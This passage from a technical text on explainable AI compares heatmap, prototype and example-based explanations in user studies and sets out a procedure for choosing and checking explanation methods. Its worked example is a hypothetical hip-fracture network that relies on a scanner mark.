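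A third of the images had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third were adversarial examples, which also had wrong labels. One set of images covered the 1,000 ImageNet categories, and the other covered 120 dog breeds.

| Shown with the label and confidence | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
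| Eye-catching object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three nearest images | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, participants shown the nearest images did significantly better than those shown Grad-CAM or the control map. All participants had seen three random images of the predicted class before each question, so the benefit did not come just from learning what the class looked like. If the network mislabelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, for example, even the nearest lorikeet images had visibly different colours. In a small follow-up with machine-learning researchers, the six shown the nearest images scored 76.67%, against 68.00% for the five shown Grad-CAM.

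The dog results, which seem to contradict this, depend on the mix of images. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how often they occur in the dataset, people with nearest images reached 82.88%. A rule that accepted labels above a confidence threshold reached 81.14%, and people with heatmaps did worse than the rule. On adversarial dog images, the confidence score alone worked best. The nearest images often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, which made the wrong label look right to non-experts.

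This experiment measures how well people check the network's answers, which they can do without understanding the network. For example, a similar image can help a person recognise a bird even if the network used the branch the bird was sitting on. Colin and colleagues came closer to testing understanding by having people predict a model's outputs after studying heatmaps.

### Heatmaps against prototypes

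*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared two heatmap methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet, with two prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, in 19 studies of 50 people each. BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small regions of an image. The table covers the task of recognising bird species.

| Result | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed a correct prediction | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
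| Believed a wrong prediction | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Chose the right prediction out of four, when the network was right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Chose the right prediction out of four, when the network was wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | – | – |

In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation. With every explanation method, they believed more than half of the wrong predictions. In the second task, they saw explanations for four possible answers, without the names of the species, and chose the one they thought was correct, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Grad-CAM did best when the network was right, but when the network was wrong, which is when people most need help, it was little better than guessing.

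Participants also rated how similar each image region was to its prototype. For ProtoTree, their ratings were almost uncorrelated with the network's similarity scores (correlation 0.06). This directly supports the concern that a prototype can look convincing for the wrong reason.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, a later paper (2023) with its own test for such networks, criticises the experiment's design because participants had to give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities and did not see the activation values the networks use. Kim and colleagues had also shortened ProtoTree's explanation to its last two decisions because the full version overwhelmed people in pilot studies. Each method explained a different network, so some of the differences in the results may come from the networks. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that heatmaps are better than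 prototypes in general, but good evidence that people overestimate how much they can learn from either.

People did better with examples than with Grad-CAM in one experiment and worse in the other. Much of this difference comes from the tasks. Given whole photographs and a named class, people could check the label themselves, whereas HIVE hid the class names and asked people to follow the network's similarity judgements. Neither experiment supports choosing a kind of explanation before specifying the task.

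### What healthcare studies test

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies, published by May 2024, in which people evaluated explanations from real AI systems. Feature importance appeared in 58 of them and was the only type of explanation in 36. Examples appeared in 14 and were the only type in three. Counterfactuals, which the review counts separately, appeared in eight. The review has no category for concept explanations, so it does not show how often researchers tested them.

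Only four of the 82 studies explicitly compared explanation methods, so the large number of studies on feature importance is evidence that it is popular, not that it works better than the alternatives. Many studies were also small, with 16 participants or fewer in 21 of the 41 purely quantitative ones.

### A procedure for choosing

No kind of explanation is best in general, so the choice should start with the question being asked. Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, points out that similar questions are easily confused. A loan applicant who asks "why not approved?" needs a contrast between the two outcomes that shows what separated her case from an approval, while one who asks "how do I get approved?" needs a counterfactual that shows a change she can make.

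The table matches common questions with a kind of explanation, the least access it requires, and a check.

| Question | Explanation | Least access | Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which part of this input mattered? | Importance scores | Outputs | Change the highest-scoring parts and run the model again | Changing random parts of the same size has as much effect |
| Does the model use a property I can name? | Concept vector | Activations, which the analyst can also alter; labelled examples | Erase the concept's direction | Erasing random directions has as much effect |
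| Does it use a property I have not thought of? | Features extracted without labels | The same, but with many unlabelled inputs | Alter the feature, and look for it in a second dictionary | The output does not change as the label predicts, or the feature does not recur |
| Which training data caused this output? | Training-data attribution | Training set, gradients and the means to retrain | Retrain without the highest-scoring group | Removing a random group of the same size has as much effect |
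| Which cases does the model treat as alike? | Nearest cases or prototypes | Activations and stored cases | Change the property they seem to share and measure the distance again | The distance hardly changes |
| What would change the answer? | Counterfactual | Outputs | Make the change in a realistic input and run the model | Only an unrealistic input changes the output |

Someone who only wants to know whether a prediction is right may do better with the model's confidence than with an explanation, as participants did on the adversarial dog images.

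The analyst should consider access next, because limited access can completely rule out a kind of explanation. If it rules out the kind that fits the question, the analyst should ask a narrower question or request more access, rather than, for example, use a heatmap to answer a question about training data.

The third consideration is whether the audience can use the explanation. A radiologist can compare two X-rays that a patient may see only as grey images, just as lay participants could not tell similar dog breeds apart. The best test is to show a few intended users correct and incorrect predictions with their explanations, and count how often they can tell which are correct. Asking whether they like the explanation is not enough, since participants in HIVE often believed explanations of wrong predictions. Such tests can be cheap. One of HIVE's Grad-CAM studies cost 70 dollars with 50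 paid online participants, although designing it took much more effort and clinicians would cost more.

The choice between the remaining methods depends on how much compute they need, which ranges from one backward pass for a gradient heatmap to several rounds of retraining for a proper check of training-data attribution. It makes sense to start with the method that can answer the question with the least compute, and move to a more demanding one if the first fails its check.

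The analyst should run the check before anyone judges whether the explanation looks reasonable. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that an unexpected heatmap can come from a flawed model or a flawed explanation method, and that a person cannot tell which by looking at it.

### A suspected scanner mark

Suppose a hospital is evaluating a network that detects hip fractures. One scanner prints a small mark in the corner of each X-ray, and the emergency department, which sees most of the fractures, uses that scanner. A radiologist suspects that the network relies on the mark. Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar case, a 2019 study by Marcus Badgeley and others in which a hip-fracture network relied on the type of scanner. The numbers below are invented.

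1. Ask what would change the answer. The analyst takes 200 unmarked X-rays that the network calls healthy and pastes the mark onto them. The output changes to "fracture" for 120 of them, a spurious score of 0.60. A meaningless mark of the same size changes only six, or 0.03, so the network responds to this particular mark and not to any added object. This test needs only the outputs.

2. Use a heatmap to see where the network responds in individual cases. The analyst must choose X-rays that contain the mark and explain the score for "fracture", because that is the class the mark predicts. If the heatmap leaves the mark dark, the pasting test is still the better evidence, and the heatmap has failed. If the heatmap highlights the mark, this agrees with the test but adds little, since heatmaps of normal networks also highlighted tags.

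3. Look for other traces of the scanner. It may also affect contrast or noise throughout the image, much like the blur that heatmaps and TCAV missed. The analyst paints out the marks and trains a probe to tell the scanners apart, using the same proportion of fractures from each. If erasing the probe's direction lowers the fracture scores of healthy emergency patients much more than erasing random directions does, the network probably uses these traces too. If it also makes the network worse at finding fractures within each scanner's images, the direction may contain information about fractures, and the result is ambiguous.

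4. Trace the shortcut to the training data. For a healthy patient whose marked X-ray caused a false alarm, the analyst ranks the training images by influence. If the suspicion is right, many of the top images should be marked X-rays with fractures. The analyst then paints out the mark in every training image and retrains. For comparison, a second network trains on images in which the analyst has painted out an equally large patch elsewhere. If the spurious score falls to about 0.03 for the first network and stays near 0.60 for the second, the marks in the training data caused the shortcut.

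Even if the first step gave a negative result, the network could still use the scanner's other traces. The hospital should also repeat the third step after retraining, because painting out the mark removes only the part of the scanner's influence that a person can see.

### Combining the kinds

The hospital's analyst started with a suspicion. An analyst without one can use concept analysis to find a possible cause and training data to test it. The analyst could extract features from the activations for a set of false alarms and find one that is active on most of them and raises the fracture score, then look at the training images that activate it most. If they all carry the scanner mark and nearly all show fractures, the feature probably represents the mark, and the model probably learned to associate it with fractures from these images. The analyst can then use training-data attribution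 to check whether these images influenced the false alarms, and retrain the model without the association to confirm the cause. Barez and colleagues describe a similar sequence for language models.

This sequence can fail at the first step if the extraction method does not isolate the signal. ACE's segmentation, for example, mostly failed to isolate the hospital tag. Agreement between the later steps can also be misleading, because a concept score and an influence score computed from the same layer's activations share any error in those activations and so are not independent evidence. Retraining is a stronger test because it changes the data and measures new outputs.

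Another combination applies feature importance to the training images themselves. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, point out that a heatmap of a test image doesn't show where the model learned a feature, while a list of influential training images doesn't show which part of them mattered. They therefore calculate how similarly a training image z and a test image x affect the weights:

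score(z, x) = cosine of the angle between ∇L(z) and ∇L(x)

Here ∇L is the loss gradient, as in TracIn. Taking the gradient of this score with respect to the training image's pixels gives a heatmap of that image. The heatmap depends on the prediction being explained. In one training photograph of a person with a dog, the person was the most influential region for a test image of a person, and the dog was for a test image of a dog.

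Bacha and George report that their method revealed shortcuts based on small patches that conventional attribution methods had missed. In the hospital's case, it could highlight the scanner mark in the influential X-rays, so nobody would have to guess what those images had in common. But the analyst would still need to choose a revealing false alarm to explain, and then recognise the highlighted region as a scanner mark.

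The same idea works in the refitted four-pixel model, where each right line in the training data contributes 1/3 to the right-line output. If the remaining error αᵢ stays fixed, the gradient of this contribution is 1/3 for x2, 1/3 for x4 and 0 for the left column. These add up to 2/3, more than the contribution itself, because the constant −1 in h2 belongs to neither pixel. The explanation identifies both the training image and the pixels that mattered in it, but it still refers to two pixels rather than a vertical line. Bacha and George note that this is less of a problem for text, because a single token usually means more than a single pixel. Earlier researchers had already scored parts of training examples in text.
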